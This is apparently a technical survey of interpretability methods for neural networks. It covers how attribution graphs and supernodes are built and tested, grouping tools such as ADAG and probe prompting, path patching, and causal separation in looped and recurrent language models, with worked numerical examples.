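Most group graphs of language models start from an attribution graph, which shows how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the current method in March 2025. Researchers call a group of features in such a graph a supernode.

The standard example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a model should complete with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic grouped the features by hand and found a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

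### From a prompt to a graph

A transformer alternates between attention and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each word's position separately. Building an attribution graph takes five steps:

1. Train a transcoder, a wide network with few active features at a time, to predict each MLP's output from its input. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to every later layer. The model with transcoders in place of its MLPs is the replacement model.
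2. Run the original model on one prompt. Record where each attention head looks, the scale that each normalisation step uses, and the transcoder's errors. Hold all of these fixed in the replacement model, which then gives the same output as the original on this prompt.
3. Compute the edges. Each feature's pre-activation, its value before the threshold that decides whether it is active, is now a sum of contributions from earlier features, input words and errors. An edge's weight is the source's activation times the fixed weight that connects it to the target.
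4. Remove the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output.
5. Group the remaining features by hand.

For example, suppose a feature's pre-activation is 2a − 3b + e plus a constant, where a and b are earlier features and e is an error. If a is 4, b is 1 and e is 0.5, the incoming edges have weights 8, −3 and 0.5.

The last step is slow. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, cite an estimate of about two hours per prompt for an experienced researcher. Researchers from five organisations have nevertheless replicated or extended the method, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues collect their work on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing model features. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies the method to a case where researchers already knew what the graph should look like.

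### Errors that enter before grouping

The transcoder can introduce spurious edges. It only has to match the MLP's output, so it may use features that don't correspond to anything the MLP computes. An edge between two such features may not reflect any influence in the model.

The transcoder's errors can also hide real influences. Error nodes have no incoming edges because the method treats them as constants. If one feature affects another through a computation that the transcoder misses, the graph shows an edge from an error node to the second feature, but no edge from the first feature to the error node.

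Holding attention fixed removes more edges. Suppose a "capital" feature makes an attention head attend to the word "Dallas" and copy information from it. The graph shows where the information came from and where it went, but it has no edge for the "capital" feature's effect on the head. The graph also omits features that are inactive on the prompt, so it doesn't show when one feature keeps another switched off, even though removing the first would turn the second on.

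Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, adapt the method to image generators and measure how much of a feature the graph leaves unexplained. Their main model, FLUX.1[schnell], processes the prompt and the image in two connected streams. Each graph explains the pre-activation of one feature at one step of image generation. The table shows each source's average share of that pre-activation, excluding a constant.

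| Source | Image features (51 graphs) | Text features (35 graphs) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier features | 46.1% | 84.1% |
| Error nodes | 30.1% | 3.5% |
| Input | 11.9% | 5.9% |
| Contributions too small to record | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| Nodes and edges removed by pruning | 4.4% | 5.8% |

The error nodes include features that were found but not traced further because of the limited computing budget. For image features, identified features therefore account for slightly less than half of the total. Even after pruning, the median graph for an image feature has 310 nodes and about 16,000 edges.

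Mazur and colleagues also combine all the positions in the image or prompt where the same feature is active, and add up its edges. A feature that raises the target at one position and lowers it at another can then seem to have little influence. This is already a form of grouping, so it can also create spurious paths. If w affects a feature only at the word "red", and the feature affects z only at the word "house", the combined graph contains a path from w to z that carries no influence. Mazur and colleagues keep a map of where each feature is active, which can help readers spot such cases.

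### Comparing predicted influence with the original model

Mazur and colleagues tested the same 86 graphs by changing the original image model. They took the 30 features in each graph that most influenced other features, removed them from that model one at a time, and measured how much the pre-activations of the other 29 changed.

To get the graph's prediction, they divided the size of each edge by the total size of all edges into the same node. They then multiplied these fractions along each path from one feature to the other and added up the products.

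The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes averaged 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features, where 1 would mean every pair was ranked correctly. Ameisen and colleagues got an average of 0.72 in a related test on a language model. Individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90, and the actual effects of pairs with about the same predicted influence could differ by a factor of ten or more.

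The prediction ignores signs, so paths that cancel in the model add up in the graph. In the earlier network, where Y = X + U and Z = Y − X + V, if X, U and V are all 1, the edges into Z have sizes 2 from Y, 1 from X and 1 from V, or 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of the total. X also supplies half of Y, so its predicted influence on Z is 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2, compared with 1/4 for V. But removing X leaves Z at 2, while removing V lowers it to 1.

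This test checks edges only indirectly, because it measures total influence along all paths. A wrong edge can go unnoticed if other paths between the same features carry most of the influence. Mazur and colleagues also ran the test on the graphs before combining positions and pruning, so it doesn't cover errors from those steps, and it doesn't test edges between supernodes.

Mazur and colleagues also tested whether the edges help to find useful features. Image models often draw a red stop sign when prompted for a white one. They suppressed a feature for red together with three others, and compared ways of choosing those three. They used eight prompts of this kind, with 30 images each.

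| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red feature and three that tend to be active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red feature and three chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference in colour between the last two rows is not statistically significant. The graph's main advantage was that it destroyed fewer objects. Features that are active together gave most of the improvement in colour without a causal graph.

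### Grouping neurons by their inputs and outputs

Arora and colleagues mostly apply ADAG, their automatic grouping tool, to the MLP neurons of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, though it can work with any kind of unit. Using neurons avoids the transcoder and its errors, but the method still holds attention fixed and treats the rest of the model as linear.

ADAG describes each neuron by an attribution profile with two parts. One lists how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation. The other lists how much the neuron contributed to each of the model's most likely next words. For each prompt, ADAG computes the cosine similarity of two neurons' input lists, a, and of their output lists, b. Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. ADAG sets negative values to zero and scores the pair as

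2ab / (a + b),

or zero if either similarity is zero. It averages this score, the harmonic mean, over all the prompts where both neurons appear in the graph.

The harmonic mean is high only when both parts match. If a is 0.9 and b is −0.5, the ordinary average is 0.2 but the score is 0. If b is instead 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the score is only 0.18. Spectral clustering then divides the neurons so that similar ones mostly end up together. The researcher chooses the number of clusters.

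This design is meant to keep neurons with opposite effects apart. If a group mixes them, raising all its members together can seem to have no effect, as with Z = Y₁ − Y₂. Arora and colleagues counted the pairs of neurons in the same cluster that had opposite effects on every recorded output.

| Method | 16 clusters | 64 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary average instead of harmonic mean, with negative scores set to zero | 1.3% | 0.5% |
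| ADAG without the normalisation that keeps clusters similar in size | 1.3% | 11.7% |
| Three standard clustering methods | 14.4–20.2% | 10.3–22.5% |

The harmonic mean accounts for only a small part of the improvement, since an ordinary average does nearly as well. With 64 clusters, the normalisation matters more.

The count is also lenient. Arora and colleagues trace five possible next words by default, and a pair that disagrees about four of them doesn't count as opposed. The count also leaves out effects on other groups. Two neurons can both make "Austin" more likely while one activates an intermediate cluster and the other suppresses it, and their effects could then cancel in the edge to that cluster.

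The clusters are also poorly separated, so many neurons would fit about as well in a neighbouring cluster. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when clusters are better separated, was 0.07 for 16 clusters and 0.19 for 64.

Arora and colleagues then set whole clusters to zero on the Dallas prompt, where the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. Removing the cluster that ADAG labels "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4 per cent. Removing "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Removing most other clusters individually had little effect.

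These tests cover only nodes, because they measure a cluster's effect on the output and not on other clusters. The label "Dallas Texas" also suggests that ADAG put the city and the state in the same cluster. If so, the step from Dallas to Texas happens inside one node, and the graph has no edge to test for that step.

Node tests can still expose a misleading label. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that sometimes leads the model to give harmful medical advice, along with 150 variants of it. Variants that relied more on the cluster "medication safety deflection" tended to produce fewer harmful answers (correlation −0.57). But removing the cluster reduced harmful answers to the original prompt from 28 per cent to none, and doubling its activity raised them to 38 per cent, the opposite of what the label and the correlation suggest. Removing another cluster, "pills safety redirect", raised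 harmful answers to 88 per cent, which was consistent with its correlation.

### Grouping features with short test prompts

Birardi and Paulo group the transcoder features of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. They test each feature on four or five short prompts, such as "A state in the United States is Texas", and apply fixed rules to its responses. The rules put a feature that responds most strongly to "Texas" in the "Texas" supernode, and a later feature that responds to "is" just before "Austin" in the "Say (Austin)" supernode. A supernode can contain features from many layers, so the group graph can have cycles even though the model has none.

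On the Dallas prompt, this method puts 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes: "capital", "state", "Texas", "Dallas", "Austin", and three that promote the words "capital", "Texas" and "Austin". A public, handmade graph on Neuronpedia has 21 features in five supernodes.

Birardi and Paulo compare the two graphs with Neuronpedia's completeness and replacement scores. Completeness is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from inside the graph, with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output. Replacement is the share of the prompt's influence on the output that stays entirely inside the graph.

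Suppose the output gets 80 per cent of its input from a feature f in the graph and the rest from features outside the graph, and f gets half of its input from a word in the prompt and half from outside the graph. The replacement score is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The completeness score gives the output weight 1 and f weight 0.8, so it is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5)/1.8, or about 0.67.

The automatic graph scores 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for the human one. But it keeps about 22 times as many features, which makes high scores easier to reach. Neither score depends on how the features are grouped, so both would stay the same if we put all 458 features into one supernode or shuffled them among the eight.

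### Swapping one state for another

Birardi and Paulo test the groups in their main experiment. They suppress the features for one state and amplify those for another, then check whether the model names the second state's capital. The 50 states give 2,450 ordered pairs, and for each pair they can change the supernodes for the city, the state, the capital, or any combination.

| Supernodes changed | Successful swaps |
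|---|---|
| City | 8.3% |
| Capital | 19.8% |
| State | 24.1% |
| State and capital | 43.6% |
| City, state and capital | 31.5% |
| Best of all seven combinations for each pair, with a search for the best strength | 72.8% |

The headline figure of 72.8 per cent counts a swap as successful if any of the seven combinations works. No single combination succeeds on more than 43.6 per cent of pairs. Searching for a better strength added only three percentage points, so most of the difference comes from choosing the combination separately for each pair.

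Birardi and Paulo give two success rates for random features. They report success on 0.7 per cent of pairs when taking the best of three random sets and searching for the best strength, but their detailed results give 4.6 per cent for single random sets at the default strength. These figures are inconsistent if both count successes in the same way, because the best of three sets could not succeed less often than the average set. The more cautious comparison uses the default strength for both supernodes and random features. The success rate is then 31.4 per cent across all three kinds of supernode and 4.6 per cent for random features, which is still a large difference.

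Another comparison uses Dallas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the source, because only the Dallas graph has human-made supernodes. The automatic supernodes succeeded for 40 states and the human-made ones for 38. What the main text calls a "random control" succeeded for 0. According to the appendix, this control uses the human-selected features with their labels shuffled. It therefore tests the grouping itself, since the labels determine which features each combination changes. However, the shuffled sets had less than a third of the human-made sets' influence in the graph, which may explain part of the failure.

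Ranking features by influence without grouping them succeeded for at most 6 of the 49 states. This comparison is uneven because the ranked features were tested with one combination per state and the supernodes with seven. Per combination, the automatic supernodes succeeded 30.1 per cent of the time and the best ranked set 12.2 per cent. In an earlier version of the test, Birardi and Paulo gave the 200 most influential features the automatic labels and all seven combinations. These features succeeded for 82 per cent of states, the same as the full method. The labels and the choice of combination therefore matter more than exactly which features are in the groups.

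Removing an answer is much easier than replacing it. In the 50-state experiment, random features removed the original capital in 83.4 per cent of attempts, and supernodes did so in 92.8 per cent. In the other three subjects Birardi and Paulo tested (books, products and paintings), random features removed the original answer more often than supernodes did. If a model stops saying "Austin" after someone removes a group, that alone is weak evidence that the group represents Austin.

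A group can also have a plausible label but the wrong effect. When Birardi and Paulo amplified the "company" features for Oculus, a maker of virtual reality headsets, the model was more likely to output "Rift", the name of a headset, than the founder's name. Some features also change groups between prompts. Of the features that appeared in the graphs of two different states, 77 per cent kept the same supernode, 16 per cent moved to a matching one, for example from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)", and 7 per cent moved to an unrelated one. For books, 40 per cent moved to an unrelated supernode, though Birardi and Paulo suspect that their method handles literary names badly.

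The experiments test nodes, but the results for single supernodes also give some evidence about edges. Changing only the state features changed the capital for 24.1 per cent of pairs, which suggests that in those pairs the state features influence the answer by some route. If the model works through a chain from city to state to capital, changing the city features should also change the answer, but this worked for only 8.3 per cent of pairs. This isn't strong evidence against the chain, because the prompt still names the original city and the model can use that name again.

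### Finding features by editing a fact

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) look for the features behind a single fact by editing the model's weights to change that fact. For example, they edit Gemma-2-2B so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. They use the same transcoder to make attribution graphs before and after the edit, then compare the two graphs. Features that disappear are candidates for Paris, and features that appear are candidates for Rome.

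A simple comparison selects far too many features. Across 500 edits, it counted an average of 94 per cent of the features in the new graph as having appeared. Friedman and Song therefore also measure how much features change on prompts about other subjects, whose facts they didn't edit. They keep only the features whose change is larger than 99 per cent of these background changes, which leaves 14 per cent.

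Friedman and Song tested the selected features in the unedited model, on 24 edits. Changing the top 5 per cent of the features that appeared raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen by influence. The two methods suppressed the old answer about equally (−42.4 and −41.3). After Friedman and Song excluded background changes, choosing by influence suppressed the old answer more (−35.3 against −24.8).

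These are again tests of nodes. Friedman and Song also tried ranking features using only changes in edges, but this was no better than choosing at random for finding the features that mattered. The edges could still be right, since an edit may change many edges that have little to do with the fact.

Another weakness of the comparison is that some differences between the two graphs may come from the transcoder, which was trained to imitate the original model and fits the edited one less well. In a test of 20 edits, the replacement score fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact but hardly changed on prompts about other facts. Friedman and Song also released a tool that sorts the features into supernodes using Birardi and Paulo's method, but they haven't tested the resulting groups.

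### Testing the whole chain from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues came closer to testing edges in their Dallas study by suppressing one supernode at a time and measuring the other supernodes as well as the output. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and those that promote "Austin". This is evidence that the groups influence one another, but a non-local failure could give the same results.

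Suppose the Dallas group has one feature d, the Texas group has t₁ and t₂, and the Austin group has a₁ and a₂. Feature t₁ copies d, and a₁ copies t₁. Feature t₂ copies the word "Dallas" directly from the prompt, and a₂ copies t₂. The score for the answer "Austin" is a₂ + d, where the d term is the shortcut from the Dallas group to the answer. On the Dallas prompt, every feature is 1.

| Group set to zero | Texas group | Austin group | Score for "Austin" |
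|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Dallas | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Texas | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Austin | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |

Suppressing any group weakens every later group and lowers the score, as the chain Dallas → Texas → Austin → answer predicts. Every edge in the chain is real, but no effect passes along it from the Dallas group to the answer, because the Dallas feature affects only t₁ and a₁, while the answer depends only on a₂ and the shortcut.

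ADAG's profiles would not separate the features in this kind of group. If a₁ also affected the answer through some other group, t₁ and t₂ would both respond to the word "Dallas" and promote "Austin", so their profiles would be identical. But only t₂ would influence the answer through a₂.

Path patching can test the whole chain if we apply it one link at a time:

1. Run the model on the Dallas prompt and on the same prompt with Oakland, where the answer is Sacramento. Record all the activations.
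2. On the Dallas prompt, give the city group its Oakland values. Recompute only the state group, and keep all other groups at their Dallas values.
3. Restore the city group. Insert the new values of the state group, and recompute only the capital group.
4. Restore the state group. Insert the new values of the capital group, let the rest of the model run, and check whether the answer moves from Austin towards Sacramento.

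In the example, we can set d to 0 instead of using another city. The Texas and Austin groups both become (0, 1), but the score stays at 2 because neither a₂ nor the shortcut has changed. The chain therefore fails the test, even though each of its edges passes. If the answer changes in a real model, the change must have travelled through all three groups, which rules out a non-local failure for that pair of cities.

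The groups need features for both places. California features are inactive on the Dallas prompt, so its attribution graph leaves them out. With groups made only from that graph, researchers could see "Austin" become less likely but not "Sacramento" take its place. Researchers should also let attention patterns change in response to each intervention, because the city may affect the state group by changing which tokens an attention head attends to.

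To judge the size of the result, researchers can also set the capital group to its full Oakland values and measure how much the answer changes. If this changes the answer to Sacramento but the change that started at the city group has little effect, the city mostly affects the answer through another route.

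## Shared weights and recurrence

An attention head drawn as one node is already a group, because a language model applies the head's weights at every token position and the node combines the resulting outputs, one for each token of the prompt. A convolution also shares weights, applying one small set at every place in an image, and a looped model does so by running the same layers several times in a row.

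### One head at three tokens

Suppose a prompt has three tokens with the values x₁, x₂ and x₃. A head copies the value of the previous token, so its output is x₁ at position 2 and x₂ at position 3. At position 1, which has no previous token, its output is 0. The network takes its answer, z, from the head's output at the last position.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Answer z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
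| Token values | 5 | 2 | 7 | |
| Head's output | 0 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Head's output if x₁ is 9 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 2 |

A graph with one node for the head contains the path x₁ → head → z. Both edges are real, since x₁ changes the head's output at position 2 and the head's output at position 3 determines z. But x₁ does not affect z on any input. This is the broken chain from earlier, with the head's outputs at different positions forming the middle group. A graph with a separate node for the head at each position has only the correct path to z, from x₂ through the head at position 3.

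Combining positions can also hide edges. Suppose we patch three edges at one position at a time, and the model's output changes by these amounts:

| Edge | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Sum | Largest effect, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

C ranks first by both sum and average, and A looks irrelevant by either measure. But C ranks last by the largest effect at any one position, so keeping only the edge with the highest sum drops the two edges with the strongest effects.

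### Finding circuits position by position

In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured both problems in GPT-2 small on the task of choosing between two names. They ranked the model's edges with and without letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions, and the two lists of the top 1 per cent of edges differed by 17.1 per cent. Lists made with the same method from different samples of prompts differed by only 3.9 per cent. Ranking edges by their largest score at any position, instead of by the sum of the sizes of their scores, changed 17.5 per cent of the top edges, compared with 3.6 per cent between samples.

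Their method scores each edge separately at each position. For a typical prompt in this task, there are about 590,000 edges in GPT-2 small and about 26 million in Llama-3-8B, so patching every edge would take too long. Instead, the method estimates each edge's effect by multiplying the change in the source's output by the gradient of the model's answer, which measures how sensitive the answer is to that change. It also scores the edges that determine which tokens a head attends to. Attribution graphs leave these edges out when they hold attention fixed.

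In one task, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The position-aware circuits reproduced its answers about as well as ordinary circuits that had orders of magnitude more edges. Part of this gain comes from how edges are counted, since an ordinary circuit must include an edge at all positions or none, and an edge that matters at one of twelve positions therefore counts twelve times. The test also ablates everything outside the circuit, so, as before, it can't rule out that the circuit is missing a backup.

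Prompts of different lengths need another kind of grouping, because the fifth token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as "subject", and add up the scores inside each span, so scores can cancel within a span. In the task with years, a language model designed one set of spans without information about which tokens mattered to GPT-2 small. This set put all four digits of the first year in one span, while people had separated the first two digits from the last two. Circuits built from the language model's spans were less faithful than those built from the human spans when the circuits were small, but more faithful when they were larger.

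The spans must also appear in the same order in every prompt. Haklay and colleagues therefore analyse "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" separately from prompts that mention John first. Putting both names in one span would allow a single analysis of both kinds of prompt, but it would mix the two names' signals.

### Changing a weight and changing an activation

Suppose a unit computes hₜ = w·xₜ at three positions. Setting h₂ to 0 replaces one equation, and h₁ and h₃ keep their values. Changing w from 1 to 2 replaces all three equations and doubles the strength of their edges. No change to w can affect only the edge at position 2. If a convolution is applied at 10,000 positions in an image, each of its weights appears in 10,000 equations.

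Many causal methods assume that mechanisms can change one at a time, for example when they compare data from before and after a change to find which mechanism changed. In a network with shared weights, we can change activations one at a time, but changing a single weight can alter edges throughout the graph. This may be one reason almost every feature looked new after Friedman and Song edited a model's weights to change one fact.

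We can include w in the graph as a variable with an arrow to every position. Changing w is then a single intervention that can affect every position. As long as w stays constant, it doesn't make h₁, h₂ and h₃ depend on one another, so shared weights alone don't break the Markov property. The results about quotient graphs still hold if every position has its own unit in the unit graph.

Treating the shared rule itself as the unit graph can lead to wrong conclusions about independence. Maier, Marazopoulou and Jensen (2013), in *Reasoning about Independence in Probabilistic Models of Relational Data*, studied such rules in databases. In one example, employees' competence affects the success of the products they work on, which affects the revenue of a business unit. The rule competence → success → revenue suggests that competence and revenue are independent given success. But if Roger and Sally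 both work on a laptop, and Sally also works on a tablet, this can fail. Given the laptop's success, a less competent Roger makes it more likely that Sally is competent, and her competence also raises revenue through the tablet's success. Roger's competence and the business unit's revenue are therefore dependent given the laptop's success. In simulations, up to half of the independence judgements that Maier and colleagues read off such rules were wrong.

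The same thing happens with tokens. Suppose a head adds each token to the previous one, so h₂ = x₁ + x₂ and h₃ = x₂ + x₃, and a later unit computes h₂ + h₃. The first token reaches the later unit only through h₂. But if h₂ is fixed, a higher x₁ means a lower x₂, which lowers h₃ and so the later unit's value. Conditioning on the head's output at every position removes this dependence, as the Markov property for groups requires.

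### Unrolled and summary graphs

A recurrent network uses its activations from one step to compute those of the next. For example, let unit a receive an input x, and let

aₜ = xₜ + 0.5bₜ₋₁ and bₜ = aₜ₋₁.

If the input is 1 at step 0 and 0 afterwards, and b starts at 0, the activations are:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

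The unrolled graph has a node for each unit at each step. It contains the chain a₀ → b₁ → a₂ → b₃ → a₄ and has no cycles, because influence only moves forward in time. The summary graph has one node for a and one for b, with arrows in both directions. It is easier to read but leaves out timing, such as the fact that a₀ affects a only at even-numbered steps.

Wahl and colleagues point out that the summary graph is the quotient of the unrolled graph in which each group contains one unit at all time steps. The summary graph's edges are therefore correct, but some of its paths may not exist in the unrolled graph. They all exist if the network has the same connections at every step and runs for long enough, because an influence that reaches a unit at step 5, for example, can leave through any of the unit's outgoing connections. But if each connection takes one step, a path with six edges can't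 carry any influence in a network that runs for four steps.

The ordinary separation rules also work on this summary graph if each unit has its own noise and we condition on a unit's whole history. This is because the unrolled graph has no cycles, and the Markov property carries over to any grouping of its nodes.

### Why ordinary separation fails in a loop

The rules can fail if we record only the values at which a network settles. With a constant input of 1, the network above settles at a = b = 2. These values satisfy a = 1 + 0.5b and b = a, so each unit depends on the other at the same time. Unrolling therefore can't remove the loop from a graph of the settled values.

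Now suppose two inputs, p and q, control the strength of the connections:

a = p·b + noise and b = q·a + noise.

Let p and q be independent, each 0 or 0.8 with equal probability. The two noise terms are independent and Gaussian, and they stay constant while the network settles. The graph contains p → a, q → b and arrows in both directions between a and b. Under the ordinary rules, conditioning on both a and b separates p from q, because the path p → a → b ← q is blocked at a and the path p → a ← b ← q is blocked at b.

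But p and q are dependent given a and b. If either p or q is 0, activity can't go round the loop. If both are 0.8, the loop amplifies the noise and spreads the pair (a, b) over an area 1/(1 − 0.64), or about 2.8, times as large, so a and b are both close to 0 only 0.36 times as often. Among the cases where a and b are both close to 0, q is therefore 0.8 half the time when p is 0, but only 0.36/1.36, or 26 per cent, of the time when p is 0.8.

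The dependence disappears if the connections have fixed strengths, as in a = 0.5b + p + noise and b = 0.5a + q + noise. The loop then amplifies the noise equally for all inputs. Claassen and Mooij write in *Establishing Markov Equivalence in Cyclic Directed Graphs* (2023) that the ordinary rules may still apply to linear or discrete models with cycles, but that nonlinear ones need a different rule, σ-separation. *Constraint-based Causal Discovery for Non-Linear Structural Causal Models with Cycles* (2018) gives another example, a cycle of four variables in which the ordinary rules miss a dependence.

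The definition of σ-separation uses strongly connected components. Such a component is a largest possible set of units in which every unit can reach every other along the arrows. A path between two units outside the conditioning set is blocked if at least one of these is true:

- The path has a collider, and the conditioning set contains neither the collider nor anything downstream of it.
- The conditioning set contains a unit on the path that isn't a collider, and the path follows an arrow from that unit into a different strongly connected component.

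In a graph without cycles, each unit is its own component, so these are the ordinary rules. In the example, a and b form one component. Conditioning on a doesn't block p → a → b ← q, because the arrow out of a stays inside the component. Conditioning on b opens the collider, so the path is open, which agrees with the 50 and 26 per cent.

*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) shows that σ-separation correctly predicts independence if the equations in each component have a unique solution. Here they do, because p·q is never 1.

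### Groups held together by feedback

Wahl and colleagues prove that feedback inside groups can guarantee a faithful group graph. Their Theorem 4 has three conditions:

1. The unit graph has the Markov property and is statistically faithful, with σ-separation in place of the ordinary rules.
2. Each strongly connected component lies inside a single group.
3. Wherever two group edges meet at a group Y, every unit in Y that belongs to one edge shares a component with some unit in Y that belongs to the other.

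The group graph is then acyclic and statistically faithful. The simplest partition that qualifies makes each strongly connected component a group.

In the settled network, we can group a and b as Y and leave p and q separate. The arrow from p goes to a and the arrow from q goes to b. Since a and b are in the same component, the third condition holds. The group graph p → Y ← q correctly implies that p and q are dependent given Y. But with fixed connection strengths, p and q are independent given Y, so the first condition fails and the group graph is unfaithful.

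The second and third conditions also make every apparent cause a true cause. For example, a feedback loop between Y₁ and Y₂ would let W affect Z through the chain W → Y → Z, which is broken without the loop.

Unrolling removes the loops, and so removes this guarantee. In the unrolled graph, a₀ can affect a₂, but no later state can affect a₀, so each unit at each step is its own component. The third condition then requires every unit that belongs to one edge to belong to the other, which rarely holds in a sparse graph. Wahl and colleagues therefore consider the theorem useless for time series recorded often enough to show each step of the feedback. Their other criterion, which requires suitable paths inside groups, still applies.

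### Causal mixing

A weaker guarantee still holds for groups of units followed through time. Wahl and colleagues call a grouping causally mixing if influence that reaches any member of a group can later reach every other member without leaving the group. More precisely, for any two members i and k of a group and any step s, there must be a directed path from i at step s to k at some later step t that moves forward one step at a time and stays inside the group.

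Their Lemma 13 states that if a grouping is causally mixing and the network has the same connections at every step, every apparent cause in the summary graph over groups is a true cause. To see why, suppose W sends an arrow to a, b sends an arrow to Z, and a and b affect each other. An influence that reaches a at step 1 can reach b at step 2 and Z at step 3. The arrow from b to Z exists at every step, so it doesn't matter when the influence reaches b.

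Causal mixing doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Wahl and colleagues give a counterexample in which conditioning on a group's whole history blocks every path between two others. We can get the same result by recording the network with inputs p and q at every step, with new inputs and new noise each time:

aₜ = pₜ·bₜ₋₁ + noise and bₜ = qₜ·aₜ₋₁ + noise.

The group of a and b is causally mixing, because each unit affects the other one step later. But given the full history of both units, aₜ and bₜ₋₁ give information only about pₜ, while bₜ and aₜ₋₁ give information only about qₜ. If the inputs are independent, they therefore stay independent given the group, although the graph p → Y ← q implies that they become dependent. p and q were dependent given the settled values because those values combined the effects of many passes around the loop, which the full history keeps separate.

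### Looped language models

A looped language model runs a block of layers several times before it produces each token. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) distinguish layers from layer executions in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. Two layers that each run eight times make 16 executions. An unrolled graph has a node for each execution, and a summary graph has a node for each layer.

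We can also group the executions by pass. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) describes a model in which attention moves information between tokens within a pass, but only the final state of one pass carries information to the next. The graph over passes is then a chain. Some models also read the prompt again at every pass, which adds an arrow from the prompt to each pass. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) studies eight looped models of both kinds. Replacing the whole state after the third pass removes all later influence of the original prompt in a model that carries the prompt only in its state, but not in one that reads the prompt again.

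Theorem 4 isn't very helpful here because of the feedback. If the layers are the units, every layer in the loop can reach every other, so the loop is one strongly connected component. The simplest qualifying partition has one node for the whole loop and separate nodes for any layers before or after it. That graph is the same before and after training. The theorem's first condition also fails, because the model has no internal noise.

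Lemma 13 does not require noise, but it does require enough passes and the same connections at every pass. For example, suppose features f and g are in the same group and f affects g only after three more passes. If f becomes active on the second of four passes, the passes end before f can affect g.

Experiments can partly answer whether the connections stay the same across passes. Blayney and colleagues tested four looped models on 256 maths problems, running the loop for up to 128 passes. In three of them, the activations after each layer soon settled at a fixed point, usually a different one for each layer. The fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. Blayney and colleagues also proved that a layer's attention pattern settles when its input does. In a model that has settled, one graph could therefore describe all later passes, but the early passes may need separate graphs.

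### The same weights can take different steps

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small models to follow arrows round a ring of 16 nodes and report the node reached after a given number of steps. One model ran a block of four layers eight times. On four-step walks, probes could read each successive node from the model's activations a few layers after the previous one, and the final node by the sixteenth layer execution. Replacing the model's internal state partway through with the state from a walk that started elsewhere confirmed that the model uses these intermediate nodes to reach its answer.

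An ordinary model with 32 separate layers solved the task in none of five training runs at the same learning rate and in four of five at a lower one. In a model trained at the lower rate, the probes found no node beyond the start in the first 25 layers. All three intermediate nodes and the answer became readable between layers 26 and 30. In the looped model, a summary graph with one node per layer would merge different steps of the walk and lose their order.

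The looped model can advance along a walk at varying speeds, so describing it with a single variable, the current node, and a rule that moves it one step per pass can be wrong. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained models on walks of eight steps. In a model with eight passes, some walks advanced mainly one node per pass, and others mainly two. A model with six passes advanced at irregular speeds. Once the predictions reached the answer, they stayed there, even when Wu and colleagues ran the loop for longer.

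They also showed that the state entering a pass can determine what the shared weights do. They left a trained model's weights unchanged and learned a linear map that adjusts each token's state before one extra pass. With this map, the pass moved the answer forward by one node in 99.6 per cent of cases, compared with 48.2 per cent without it, and a different map moved the answer forward by two nodes in 98.2 per cent.

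Part of this control works through attention. Suppose the model is about to move from C to D in one run and from A to B in a second run, whose graph also contains an arrow from C to E. If we copy only the attention pattern from the first run into the second, a head should look up C in the second graph and find E. If we copy the head's whole output, the answer should be D. Wu and colleagues got E in 77.8 per cent of cases when copying the pattern and D in 80.9 per cent when copying the output. In a version of this experiment with Ouro, where the model had to track who held a letter after several transfers, the figures were 71.1 and 93.8 per cent.

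Because the connections in use can change between passes, a summary graph can contain a path whose edges are active in the wrong order for influence to travel along it. Suppose B affects C only on the first pass, and A affects B only on the second. The summary graph contains A → B → C, but by the time A affects B, B no longer affects C. Patching A on one pass and measuring C on every later pass would reveal this, but averaging the edges over passes would not.

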